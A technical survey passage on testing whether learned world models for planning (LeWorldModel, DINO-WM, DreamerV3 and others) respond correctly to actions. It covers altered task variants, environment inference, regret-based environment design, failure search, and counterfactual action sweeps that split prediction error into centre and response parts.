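Nam and colleagues tested five image-based models trained only on the standard tasks: LeWorldModel, DINO-WM, the Sensorimotor World Model, and two models that generate images, DriftWorld and IRASim. The Sensorimotor World Model prevents collapse by requiring that the action be recoverable from consecutive latent vectors. The researchers also trained three oracle-state predictors, which receive positions and angles from the simulator instead of images. If an oracle-state predictor also fails, a poor encoder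 can't be the whole explanation.

In the planning tests, the goal was a state that occurred 25 steps later in a recorded episode, and the planner had 50 steps to reach it. The table gives success rates as percentages, with standard tasks marked "base". The oracle column is for the predictor that uses LeWorldModel's transition network. The table omits IRASim because its success rate was only 5% on the standard Push-T task.

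| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | Oracle state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (base) | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| TR-Route (free) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| Push-T (base) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 93 |
| Avoid-T (free) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 71 |
| Push-T Anti-goal (contact) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 81 |
| Insert-Peg (base) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 74 |
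| Avoid-Peg (free) | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 17 |
| Cube (base) | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 19 |

LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85% on Push-T to 27% on Avoid-T. A predictor with the same type of transition network, trained on the same task with true positions as input, succeeded every time on Avoid-T, and its one-step error was only 1.2 times its error on Push-T. The logs therefore contained enough moves away from the block for a model to learn their effects, so LeWorldModel's failures must come at least partly from its encoder or from how its latent space guides the planner. The Sensorimotor World Model, which shares LeWorldModel's architecture but not its training objective, did as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T.

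The oracle-state predictors failed on contact-rich tasks too. The one-step error of the predictor in the table was 476 times the base error on Stack-T, 52 times on Push-T Anti-goal, 54 times on Extract-Peg and 940 times on Cube-Diagonal, compared with 0.05 to 14 times on the free-space tasks. The largest ratios look worse than they are because the base errors are tiny. On Stack-T, for example, the error rose from about 0.000005 to 0.002. But success fell on all four contact-rich tasks, so encoders can't be the only problem.

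Some of that drop may occur because the contact-rich variants are harder for any model, even one trained on them. Nam and colleagues used the variants only for testing, so they had no such model for comparison. The oracle-state predictor rose from 30% on Cube to 95% on Cube-Hop even though its one-step error was 14 times higher there, so Cube-Hop is surely an easier task. Training a model on each variant's data would show how much of each change is due to difficulty.

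Planning could also get worse when prediction error rose only slightly or even fell. LeWorldModel's one-step error on Avoid-T was only 1.4 times its error on Push-T, but its success rate fell by two-thirds. All five image-based models had lower 25-step error on TR-Route than on TwoRoom, but three of them planned worse. Unfamiliar images can't explain the worse planning on TR-Route, because only the agent's position changes in the picture and the positions are familiar. In the other environments, a combination of two familiar positions can produce an unfamiliar image, which checking each factor separately doesn't detect.

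Nam and colleagues looked for the shortcut more directly by changing the action given to LeWorldModel while keeping the state fixed. Their sensitivity score for a state s with logged action a is

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′)‖,

where φ is the model's internal representation and a′ runs over nine alternative actions. The score was lower where the expert's behaviour was most constrained, such as where the expert typically approached the block in Push-T. This fits the idea that the model partly substitutes the expert's habit for the supplied action. But a low score doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, because the score isn't compared with the action's real effect.

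### Splitting the training data to reveal a shortcut

Nam and colleagues could design Avoid-T because they knew how the expert behaved. When nobody knows which shortcut to suspect, a search can sometimes find an environment that exposes it. Creager and colleagues do this for image classifiers without new images. Their method, environment inference, splits the training set into two artificial environments in which a fixed model's scores relate differently to the labels.

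Let f(xᵢ) be the model's score for image i, yᵢ the label and qᵢ(e) the probability that the image belongs to environment e. If we multiply all scores by a number w, the loss that environment e contributes is

Rₑ(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ(w f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where N is the number of images and ℓ is the loss on one image. The method chooses the probabilities qᵢ(e) to make the derivative of Rₑ at w = 1 as large as possible in size. The derivative is zero if the scores already have the best scale for that environment. If it is far from zero, the model is too confident or not confident enough there.

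Suppose colour matches the label in 85% of training images and the model uses only colour. Minimising cross-entropy gives it scores of ±1.73, the logarithm of 85/15. At this minimum, the derivative of the average loss with respect to a factor multiplying the scores is zero across the whole training set. If we put the matching images in one environment and the rest in another, the derivative is −0.26 in the first and +1.47 in the second. Slightly more confidence in colour would therefore lower the loss in the first environment and raise it in the second. A random split would leave both derivatives near zero.

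The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Adjust the probabilities by gradient ascent until the two environments differ as much as possible in this sense.
3. Train a new model to do well in both environments.

On Waterbirds, the second step put most of the images with mismatched backgrounds into the same environment without background labels. Creager and colleagues report that the third step then raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for training with the true groups. On Colored MNIST, training with the inferred split gave 68.4% accuracy on the reversed images, compared with 65.5% for the split that comes with the dataset.

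However, the search can find a split even for a model that has no shortcut. If a classifier uses only the shape of the digits, separating the correctly labelled images from the mislabelled ones produces the same kind of difference as separating colours did. When Creager and colleagues lowered the share of wrong labels below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour, so the reference model learned shape and the method failed. With a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference, the method worked at every level of label noise. A split therefore shows which images a model gets wrong, but someone still has to look at them to see why.

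### Searching for environments by regret

Environment inference can only rearrange existing examples, whereas a search in a simulator can build new ones. However, an adversary that only tries to minimize the agent's reward can succeed by walling off the goal, which produces an unsolvable maze from which nothing can be learned.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) replaced low reward with high regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. Its algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks together: the agent of interest (the protagonist), a second agent used to estimate the best achievable reward (the antagonist), and an adversary that designs environments.

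1. The adversary places the start, the goal and the obstacles.
2. Both agents attempt the resulting maze several times.
3. The algorithm computes the regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for high regret and the protagonist for low regret.

Regret is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. In an unsolvable maze both agents get nothing, so the regret is zero. If the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.1, the regret is 0.8. Because quick solutions earn more, the adversary gains most by building the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if it can't do better by changing its policy, and the antagonist and adversary can't do better by changing theirs, even jointly. Training may never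 reach that point.

PAIRED agents solved two hand-designed mazes, Labyrinth and Maze, in 40% and 18% of trials respectively. Agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. None of the agents had trained on these mazes. In a mechanism shift that changed the mass and friction of a simulated hopping robot, the PAIRED agent also coped better than one trained against a reward-minimising adversary.

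Searching for high-regret environments keeps mazes solvable and also favours environments where a shortcut fails. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if a policy that is best for the wrong goal can do badly on the right one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that is best for the wrong goal then loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing on the other levels. If training stops within ε of the best average reward, it may therefore stop at this policy when α ≤ ε. By contrast, a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best reward on every mixture of levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels.

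One set of experiments used three grid worlds, including a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner. A level was distinguishing if the intended goal and the shortcut called for different behavior. Agents trained on a fixed mixture of levels pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mixture in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The best of them, which edits existing levels and knows the true maximum reward, worked at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create some.

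### Searching for failures of a world model

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents BasinLens, an algorithm that searches for ordinary starting conditions from which a fixed world model predicts badly. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, each candidate specifies a valid setup, such as where the agent, the block and the goal are. BasinLens measures a candidate's risk by running it with eight random seeds and averaging the four largest errors in the final predicted state. It subtracts a penalty if too little happens in the run.

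1. It measures a few random candidates.
2. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that estimates the risk of untested candidates and how uncertain each estimate is.
3. It shortlists candidates whose estimate plus uncertainty is high, and candidates that differ in one setting from the worst found so far.
4. It measures the most promising one and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

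The researchers then measure the worst candidates again with new seeds, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

With 64 measurements on a grid of 12,016 candidates, BasinLens found a candidate above a fixed risk threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 40.6% for a search guided by the Gaussian process alone and 10.9% for random search. The difference between BasinLens and the Gaussian process search could be chance (p = 0.061). The worst risk found averaged 1.572 for BasinLens and 1.512 for random search, so the methods differed more in how often they crossed the threshold than in how bad the failures were. For some other models, including two trained on Atari games, simpler searches did best.

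The failures were clustered. On another grid, candidates one step away from the eight worst had an average risk of 1.252, about twice the 0.608 average for neighbors of middling candidates. In a two-room environment, changing only the agent's starting position raised the error in its predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The error of the probe used to read positions from the latent vectors rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, so most of the increase came from the prediction.

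Such a search finds errors, but it doesn't identify a shortcut. A prediction may fail, for example, because the outcome depends on a fraction of a pixel at the moment of contact. To show that a shortcut is responsible, a tester has to find what the failures have in common and then vary that property alone. Shi and colleagues also warn that a valid condition need not be common, so their success rates don't measure how often a model would fail in use.

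### When is a variant fair?

A sceptic could object that failing in an adversarial environment is no evidence of a shortcut, because an adversary can always find an environment where a model fails. Measuring regret excludes environments that no model could solve, and support checks exclude environments with unfamiliar parts, but some unfair tests remain.

Regret compares the agent with a policy that may know more than the agent could. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and there is time to open only one. A policy that knows the right door always succeeds, but an agent that doesn't can guarantee only a 50% chance, so a regret of 0.5 remains even without a shortcut. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem in their main theorems by letting the agent's policy observe the whole level. When the policy can't see the whole level, their guarantee has to allow for unavoidable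 regret.

The best achievable reward is also hard to estimate. In a grid world with keys and chests, the estimate was the highest reward the agent had ever achieved on that level. Agents rarely got a high reward by chance on the distinguishing levels, where chests were scarce, so the estimate was too low and the search selected too few of those levels. The level-editing method then did worse than training on a fixed mixture.

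Support checks show that each part of a test appeared in training, but the training data may still not determine what happens when the parts combine. Nam and colleagues describe a condition under which the data are enough: each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, the relevant values of those variables occurred together in training, and the model learned the dependence correctly. In Avoid-T, the agent's next position depends on its current position and action, regardless of where the block is. The expert may never have moved away from a distant block, but it probably made the same movement from the same place when the block was elsewhere. A good model could learn the effect from those examples, as the oracle-state predictors evidently did.

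Contact is different because the block's movement depends on where the agent touches it, from what angle and how hard. The checks can pass when each of these values is familiar, even if the combination never occurred in training. Cube-Diagonal also introduces a type of grip that was absent from training. Failures on contact-rich variants therefore show that the models haven't learned general rules of contact, but they don't show that the models could have learned such rules from those logs.

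### When an attacker picks the variant

A tester wants an altered environment that is solvable and made of familiar parts, and a failure that is easy to interpret. An attacker who only wants the system to fail can use an unsolvable environment, an unfamiliar object or a small disturbance of the camera image. An attacker can also exploit rare failures. If a model fails in one situation out of 10,000, ordinary users will seldom see it fail, but someone who can create that situation can produce the failure every time.

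The attacker can also adapt to the model. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that weak, manually tuned attacks make agents that use world models look more robust than they are. Their method automates the choice of attack type, strength and effort, using the results of earlier attempts to select the next. A model that passes a fixed set of variants may still fail against this kind of search.

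A planner can have a similar effect without an attacker, because it searches for actions that the model scores well. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested this on DINO-WM and LeWorldModel by running the planner's current plan after each of 30 search rounds and comparing its predicted cost with its true cost. On some problems, an earlier round had found a plan that worked, but further search ended in one that the model scored well and that failed in the simulator. None of the scores tested reliably distinguished these failed plans from successful ones.

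## Does the model respond to the action at all?

A counterfactual action sweep changes only the action, whereas a model tested in an altered environment can fail for several reasons at once. The sweep runs the predictor from one fixed state on many alternative actions and measures how much the predictions differ. If the model has learned the expert's habit instead of the action's effect, it will predict almost the same outcome for every action.

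The sweep comes in three grades, each of which needs more access to the environment than the one before:

1. An input sweep changes only the action that the model receives and measures the spread of its predictions. It needs the model and some recorded observations.
2. An action swap replaces the recorded action with one from another episode and compares both predictions with the recorded future. It also needs the recorded outcomes.
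3. A simulator fork saves the simulator's state, executes every action from it, and compares the real responses with the predicted ones. It needs an environment that the tester can reset exactly.

### A sweep with four actions

Suppose an agent is at (0, 0), with a block somewhere to its right, and each action moves it one unit right, left, up or down. The expert always moved right from here. A shortcut model has learned this habit, and its predictions hardly depend on the action:

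| Action | Real outcome | Shortcut model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Right (logged) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Left | (−1, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| Up | (0, 1) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| Down | (0, −1) | (0.95, −0.05) |

The model's error on the log is zero, because the log contains only the first row.

#### Input sweep

Let z be the latent vector of the fixed state, ẑₖ the prediction for action k, and z̄ the average of these predictions. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* measures action sensitivity with 32 random actions per state and the ratio

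spread / motion = (average of ‖ẑₖ − z̄‖²) / (average of ‖ẑₖ − z‖²),

where the researchers average the top and bottom over many states before dividing. The motion equals the spread plus ‖z̄ − z‖², the part of the predicted change that is common to all actions. The ratio is therefore the share of predicted motion that depends on the action, and it lies between 0 and 1. A model that predicts a large change, but the same one for every action, scores 0.

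The example uses positions in place of latent vectors. The shortcut model's spread is 0.0025 and its motion is 0.905, so the ratio is about 0.003. The real outcomes would give a ratio of 1.

Other papers use simpler input sweeps. One is the sensitivity score that Nam and colleagues used to look for shortcuts in Push-T. *ActSWM* (2026), a paper on planning in open-world games, compares only two inputs, the recorded action sequence and a sequence of zeros.

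An input sweep can't show whether a response is correct, because it never uses a real outcome. A low ratio may even be right, for example when the agent is stuck in a corner and most actions have the same result.

#### Action swap

Let a be the executed action, a′ an action from another episode, and z⁺ the latent vector of the observation that really followed. For some measure of distance d, the test computes

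gap = d(ẑ(a′), z⁺) − d(ẑ(a), z⁺).

A positive gap means the model predicts the recorded future better when it receives the action that caused that future. With squared distance, a perfect model in the example has gaps of 4 for left, 2 for up and 2 for down. The shortcut model's gaps are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005.

However, all three of the shortcut model's gaps are positive. A tester who only counted how often the model predicts better with the executed action would give it a perfect score, so the size of the gap matters as well as its sign.

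The test can't show whether the prediction for a′ is correct, because the log doesn't contain the outcome of a′ from that state. Suppose a third model reverses the effect of the action and predicts (3, 0) for left, (2, −1) for up and (2, 1) for down. It has the same gaps as the perfect model. The error can also rise just because the state and the substituted action never occurred together in training, which makes the prediction an extrapolation.

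#### Simulator fork

A fork supplies the missing outcomes. Let Δ be the real difference between the outcomes of a′ and a, and Δ̂ the predicted difference. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, define the error of the response as

response error = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

It is 0 if the predicted response is exact and 1 if the model ignores the change of action. Above 1, the model would have done better to ignore it. For the switch from right to left in the example, Δ is (−2, 0) and the shortcut model's Δ̂ is (−0.1, 0), so the error is 1.9/2 = 0.95. The other two switches give the same value. The input sweep gives the reversed model a lower ratio than the perfect one, but only the fork shows that the reversed responses are wrong:

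| Model | Spread / motion | Average gap | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.95 |
| Reversed | 0.2 | 2.67 | 2 |

The two runs must differ only in the action. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore restores the complete physical state, including velocities and contacts that a single image doesn't show. A simple check is to run the same action twice from the saved state. In *Do-JEPA* (2026), which compares each action with a null action, the replay matched the original exactly.

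Latent vectors have no natural units, so Gaggar and colleagues use a linear probe to convert them into positions of the robot and the object. To measure the probe's own errors, they also apply it to the latent vectors of the real outcomes, which gives the lowest response error a model could be expected to reach with that probe.

In one experiment, "Latent Shortcut Learning" compares two versions of a dynamics predictor for a peg-insertion robot, one trained on expert demonstrations and the other on demonstrations with noise added to the actions. Both had a one-step error of 0.025 in the predicted state. The response error was 0.89 for the first version and 0.65 for the second, and the probe alone accounted for 0.30. The one-step error therefore didn't show that the second version was better at predicting the effect of a changed action.

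This test works only in simulators because it requires resetting to exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a real robot and a real object. The result also holds only for the states, actions and number of steps tested.

### Tracing an action from particles to prediction

*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) uses simulator forks to find where the effect of an action gets lost. The simulator contains a soft disk or bar made of particles. Each action sets the place and force of a push and stays the same for three frames. The model, a small JEPA, receives a 64 × 64 image of the material's density and its velocity in two directions. Rendering rounds the particles' positions and stores each value as one of 256 levels.

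Subramanian trained the model on 1,800 episodes of 16 frames and tested it on another 200. At each of 3,000 test transitions, two copies of the simulator started from the same saved state. One executed the recorded action and the other an action from a different episode. Subramanian then compared the two copies at four levels:

1. Particles: the actions did change the physics, but very slightly. The median difference in position after one step was less than a thousandth of a pixel.
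2. Images: 41.5% of the image pairs were identical in every pixel, even though the particles had moved differently. Another 48.5% differed only in the velocity channels.
3. Target embeddings: these are the latent vectors of the two real next images, and the distance between them is the response that the model should have predicted.
4. Predictions: the model predicted the next latent vector twice from the same current image, once with each action.

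The last two levels give a response ratio,

‖ẑ(a) − ẑ(a′)‖² / ‖z⁺(a) − z⁺(a′)‖²,

where z⁺(a) is the latent vector of the real next image after action a. Subramanian computed it for the 579 cases in which the images differed most, roughly the top third of those that differed at all. The median was 0.0051 in one training run and 0.0217 in another. Because the distances are squared, this means that the predictions typically moved about 7% and 15% as far as they should have.

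The predictor's output varied more overall than the target embeddings did, so low overall variation does not explain the small ratios. Correcting for this difference lowered the ratios further, to 0.0027 and 0.0116.

To test whether the predictor barely responded to any input, Subramanian kept the action fixed and shifted the current latent vector in a random direction, by the same distance that the change of action had moved the target embedding. In the same visible cases, the squared change in the prediction was 190 and 53 times larger than when the action changed. The predictor could therefore respond to its input, but it responded mainly to the state. This is also what one would expect from a model that largely carries the current state forward, since a predictor that only copied its input would have scored about 196 and 46 on this test, the reciprocals of the response ratios.

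Swapping actions gave the same result as the forks. At the start of each new push, replacing the action changed the one-step error by −0.010% to +0.039% in four training runs. Subramanian also trained four matching models without action input, and two of them had lower ten-step error than the corresponding models that received actions. Removing the loss terms that keep latent vectors spread out reduced the ten-step error about eightfold, but swapping actions still changed the one-step error by less than 0.02%.

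Training may have produced this result because learning the effect of the action could have lowered the loss by well under 1%. In a typical visible case, changing the action moved the target embedding by a squared distance of 0.00041 per dimension in one run and 0.00014 in the other, while the average one-step prediction error was about 0.07 in both.

Strong damping in the simulator removes nearly half of the velocity between frames, so each push has little lasting effect. This failure may therefore not carry over to tasks where actions have larger effects. The fork results come from only two training runs, and Subramanian did not test planning or check whether the small predicted responses pointed in the right direction.

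### Why the visibility check comes first

If two actions lead to identical images, a perfect model would make the same prediction for both. This was the case in 41.5% of Subramanian's one-step comparisons, and a tester who didn't check the images would count all of those comparisons as failures of the predictor.

Invisible effects also distort the response ratio, because they make its denominator zero or close to zero. Subramanian excluded every pair whose target embeddings were almost the same, which removed about 42% of the 3,000 pairs in each run. Small denominators are also a reason to report medians, since a few ratios with tiny denominators can dominate an average.

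Running the simulation longer made more effects visible, but about 32.5% of the image pairs were still identical after three steps, and the share was no lower after five. Since visibility depends on the number of steps, it makes sense to check it over as many steps as the planner looks ahead.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, makes this order a formal part of the test. One experiment concerned how changes in a simulated runner's actions affect its speed:

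1. A probe has to recover the current speed from the latent vectors of real observations.
2. The probe has to detect the real effect of the changed actions in the latent vectors of the real outcomes.
3. Only if both conditions hold does Vakalis compare the model's predicted effect with the real one.

If either of the first two checks fails, the test is inconclusive about the predictor, because a poor score might come from the observations, the encoder or the probe.

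The same caution applies when a probe fails to find a property in the latent representation. Subramanian's objects came in three degrees of stiffness, and probes on the latent vectors identified the right one about as often as guessing would. Classifiers trained on the images themselves did no better, and even the particles' positions, velocities and deformations didn't reliably reveal the stiffness. The pushes were evidently too weak and brief to show how stiff an object was, so the encoder had little information about stiffness to discard.

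The encoder can also discard an effect that is visible in the image. The real and predicted responses are then both tiny in latent space, and their ratio may look normal. A tester should therefore compare the images as well as the latent vectors.

### When little of the frame responds

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* describes an example of this last problem, an encoder that discards both the pusher and the objects. The researchers built a task called SLIM, in which a small disc pushes one of several small objects. LeWorldModel succeeded in 98% of trials on Push-T but in only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM.

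In an input sweep, the ratio of spread to motion was 0.67 on Push-T and 0.00038 on SLIM. On SLIM, a probe of the latent vectors located the pusher no better than always guessing its average position. Adding a loss that requires the action to be recoverable from consecutive latent vectors raised the ratio on SLIM to between 0.56 and 0.61.

They suspected that the original encoder failed because actions change so little of the image. When the disc moves at random, it rarely touches an object, so most of the picture stays the same. To test this, they built versions of SLIM in which random actions changed more of the frame, and trained the ordinary LeWorldModel on each:

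| Version of SLIM | Share of frame that changes per step | Spread / motion | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.35% | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| Objects with twice the radius | 0.36% | 0.0003 | 0% |
| Lighter objects, larger and faster pusher | 1.10% | 0.88 | 10% |
| Light objects, still larger pusher | 1.65% | 0.88 | 53% |

Enlarging the objects made no difference, because the disc still seldom hit them. When actions changed more of the frame, the same model with the same training loss became sensitive to actions and began to plan. This is good evidence that the amount of visible change matters, but it doesn't completely isolate the cause, because the last two versions changed several things together, including the pusher's size and speed. Each row also comes from only one training run. The task became slightly easier too, since random actions succeeded in about 4% of trials on those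 two versions, which makes the 10% in the third row less impressive.

No single threshold works for all environments. On Push-T, LeWorldModel plans well even though random actions change only 0.57% of the frame per step.

The ratio is most useful as a quick screening test before planning. The researchers trained 28 configurations that differed in task, encoder and training loss, and every one with a ratio below about 0.05 failed to plan. Above 0.05, success rates ranged from 1% to 83%. One model with a larger encoder had a ratio of 0.525 but succeeded in only 3.3% of trials. A very low ratio is therefore a good reason to reject a model for tasks like these, but a high ratio is weak evidence that it will plan well. The cutoff comes from these 28 configurations and could differ for other tasks.

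### Models that do respond

Models that don't respond to the action at all seem to be unusual on the standard tasks. Min and colleagues tested five types of world model, including LeWorldModel, PLDM, DINO-WM and DreamerV3, on four tasks. They replaced the actions with their average or shuffled them between examples. Both changes raised the one-step error of all 20 trained models. The error rose least for DreamerV3 on Push-T, by 20% with average actions and 34% with shuffled ones. The corresponding changes in error for Subramanian's models were below 0.04%.

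Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a larger action swap in *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*. They studied robots that plan up to 50 actions at a time and must decide how many to carry out before they look again. To help with this decision, they trained a predictor of the latent representation that the robot's control model will have after a given number of the planned actions.

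To test whether the predictor used those actions, the experiment replaced them with actions from another episode of the same task, keeping the current state and the recorded future fixed. The test covered 36,843 pairs from 960 held-out episodes. Predictions from the executed actions were closer to the recorded future than predictions from the substituted actions in 89.3% of pairs at 5 steps ahead, and in up to 95.2% at longer horizons.

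The gaps were large here, which a high percentage alone doesn't guarantee, as the four-action example showed. Predictions from the executed actions had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the real future, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Predictions from the substituted actions averaged 0.53. The average gap grew from 0.16 at 5 steps to 0.58 at 50, as one would expect if different actions lead to increasingly different outcomes over time.

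However, the training loss contained much the same test. Kim and colleagues penalised the predictor unless the executed actions gave better predictions than substituted ones by a margin of 0.1. They also trained part of the encoder that produces the target vectors alongside the predictor, which may have made the effects of different actions easier to tell apart. Their result shows that a predictor can learn to depend on its action input and that this carries over to new episodes, but not that ordinary prediction training would have been enough. The predictions for the substituted actions could still be wrong, since the recorded data contain no outcomes for them.

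## Does a model that responds to actions predict their effects correctly?

A model can respond to every change of action and still predict the wrong effects. In the four-action example, the reversed model's predictions moved as far apart as the real outcomes, but in the opposite directions. To catch such errors, a tester has to compare the direction of the predicted and real responses as well as their size. Min and colleagues do so by splitting the prediction error into two parts.

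### Centre and response

Suppose a tester runs K action sequences from one saved state. For sequence j, let pⱼ be the latent vector that the model predicts for the endpoint and zⱼ the latent vector of the real endpoint. Their averages over the K sequences, p̄ and z̄, are the predicted and real centres, the part of the outcome that all the sequences share. What remains, r̂ⱼ = pⱼ − p̄ and rⱼ = zⱼ − z̄, is the predicted and real response to the action. The error for sequence j is therefore

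pⱼ − zⱼ = (p̄ − z̄) + (r̂ⱼ − rⱼ).

Squaring this produces a cross term, but the cross term averages to zero because the responses sum to zero over the K sequences. That leaves

(1/K) Σ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖r̂ⱼ − rⱼ‖².

The first term on the right is the centre error and the second is the response error.

A shortcut can cause both centre error and response error. In the four-action example, the real outcomes lie one unit to the right of, left of, above and below the start, so their centre is (0, 0). The shortcut model's predictions all lie within 0.05 of (0.95, 0), so its centre error is 0.95², or about 0.90. Its responses have length 0.05 where they should have length 1, so its response error is also 0.95². The two errors are equal because the model predicts the logged action's outcome exactly, which requires the centre error to cancel the response error for that action.

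### Scale and direction

Min and colleagues divide the response error by the squared size of the real responses:

Q = Σ ‖r̂ⱼ − rⱼ‖² / Σ ‖rⱼ‖².

Q is 0 if every response is exact and 1 if the model ignores the action. Now let g be the scale of the predicted responses, meaning their overall size divided by that of the real ones, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the two sets of responses, each strung together into one long vector. Expanding the square in the numerator gives Σ‖r̂ⱼ‖² + Σ‖rⱼ‖² − 2Σ r̂ⱼ·rⱼ, and dividing by Σ‖rⱼ‖² gives

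Q = 1 + g² − 2gc.

A model whose responses have the right size but mostly the wrong direction (g = 1, c = 0.33) has Q = 1 + 1 − 0.66 = 1.34, which is worse than ignoring the action. If its responses shrink to a third of their size (g = 0.33), Q falls to 1 + 0.11 − 0.22 = 0.89, although their direction is no better.

Completing the square shows why:

Q = (1 − c²) + (g − c)².

For any positive c, Q is lowest at g = c, and only predicting the direction better can bring it below 1 − c². A model trained on squared error therefore has a lower loss if it responds weakly where it can't predict the direction. So a model that scores low in an input sweep may have learned the expert's habit, or it may be unable to predict the direction of the action's effect.

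The figures of 1 and 0.33 come from a real case. Min and colleagues measured DreamerV3's responses to four action sequences from each of 64 states, 25 environment steps ahead. One of the tasks was Reacher, in which a jointed arm has to match a target pose.

| Task | Scale g | Direction cosine c | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0.987 | 0.873 | 0.252 |
| Reacher | 0.997 | 0.741 | 0.518 |
| Push-T | 1.003 | 0.332 | 1.339 |

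An input sweep would barely distinguish these three rows, because the scale is within 2% of correct in all of them. On Push-T, the predicted direction also got worse with distance. At 5 environment steps, the cosine was 0.56 and Q was 0.84, so the model's predictions were still slightly better than predicting no response.

There is some evidence that training shrinks responses. When Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel's prediction network further on Push-T with ordinary squared error, the scale at 100 environment steps fell from 0.71 to 0.25, with no clear change in direction. But the same training improved the direction on TwoRoom and Cube.

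### Which part matters for choosing actions?

A planner ranks candidates by the squared distance between their predicted endpoint and the goal. A centre error moves every predicted endpoint by the same vector d = p̄ − z̄, which changes the difference between the scores of candidates i and j by

2 d · (pᵢ − pⱼ).

A centre error can therefore change the ranking only if it lies partly along the directions in which the candidates differ. Suppose two candidates actually end at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the goal is at (1, 0). A centre error of 5 units upwards changes their scores to 26 and 25, so the planner still picks the correct one. A centre error of 0.6 units to the right changes the scores to 0.16 and 0.36, so the planner picks the wrong one.

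To find out which part of the error does more harm in practice, Min and colleagues tested PLDM, DINO-WM, DreamerV3 and PreJEPA on Push-T, TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube. PreJEPA, like DINO-WM, trains a prediction network on top of the frozen DINOv2 encoder. The test had four steps:

1. They took 256 new starting states per task and, for each, the 300 action sequences that LeWorldModel's planner proposed in its last search round.
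2. They ran every sequence in the simulator and recorded how far it physically ended from the goal.
3. They repaired each model's predictions in two ways, using the real outcomes. Centre repair replaced p̄ with z̄ and kept the predicted responses. Response repair did the reverse.
4. They compared how well the repaired scores ranked the 300 sequences, and how close to the goal the 30 best-scoring ones really came.

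The centre error was the larger part of the prediction error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, response repair led to a better ranking and a better top 30 than centre repair did, even though it left more prediction error. These six were DINO-WM on Reacher, DreamerV3 on Push-T and TwoRoom, and PreJEPA on every task except Cube. Centre repair was not clearly better for the ranking or the top 30 in any of the 16 combinations.

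The mismatch can be large, as it is for DINO-WM on Reacher. In an earlier sample of 64 states, centre repair removed 92% of the squared error but left the rank correlation with the true distances almost unchanged, at 0.63 to 0.64. Response repair removed the other 8% and raised the correlation to 0.84.

This comparison is somewhat unequal, because centre repair supplies one true vector per state and response repair supplies 300. It shows which errors affect decisions, but not which would be easier to fix. A related test corrected either the overall size of the predicted responses or their pattern of directions and relative lengths. Correcting the pattern led to better decisions than correcting the size in all 12 combinations outside Cube. This is consistent with direction being the main problem, but correcting the pattern also supplies far more information.

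Whether centre error is the larger part also depends on the choice of sequences. Candidates from a planner's last round are probably much alike, which leaves little room for response error. The DreamerV3 table used four sequences per state that varied more, and response error was the larger part in 15 of 16 combinations.

#### Where LeWorldModel differs

In a separate study of LeWorldModel, Min and colleagues got the opposite result. They selected the 30 best candidates after each kind of repair, averaged their action sequences and ran the average in the simulator, as a planner might. Centre repair brought the agent closer to the goal than response repair on Push-T and Reacher, and the other two tasks showed no clear difference. The averaging doesn't explain this, because centre repair already looked better on the individual candidates for Push-T and Reacher. The studies used different models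 and different sets of states, and nobody has yet isolated which difference matters. The geometry doesn't explain the conflicting results either, because a later check found that the part of the centre error lying along the candidates' differences was no smaller in the six combinations that favoured response repair than in several others.

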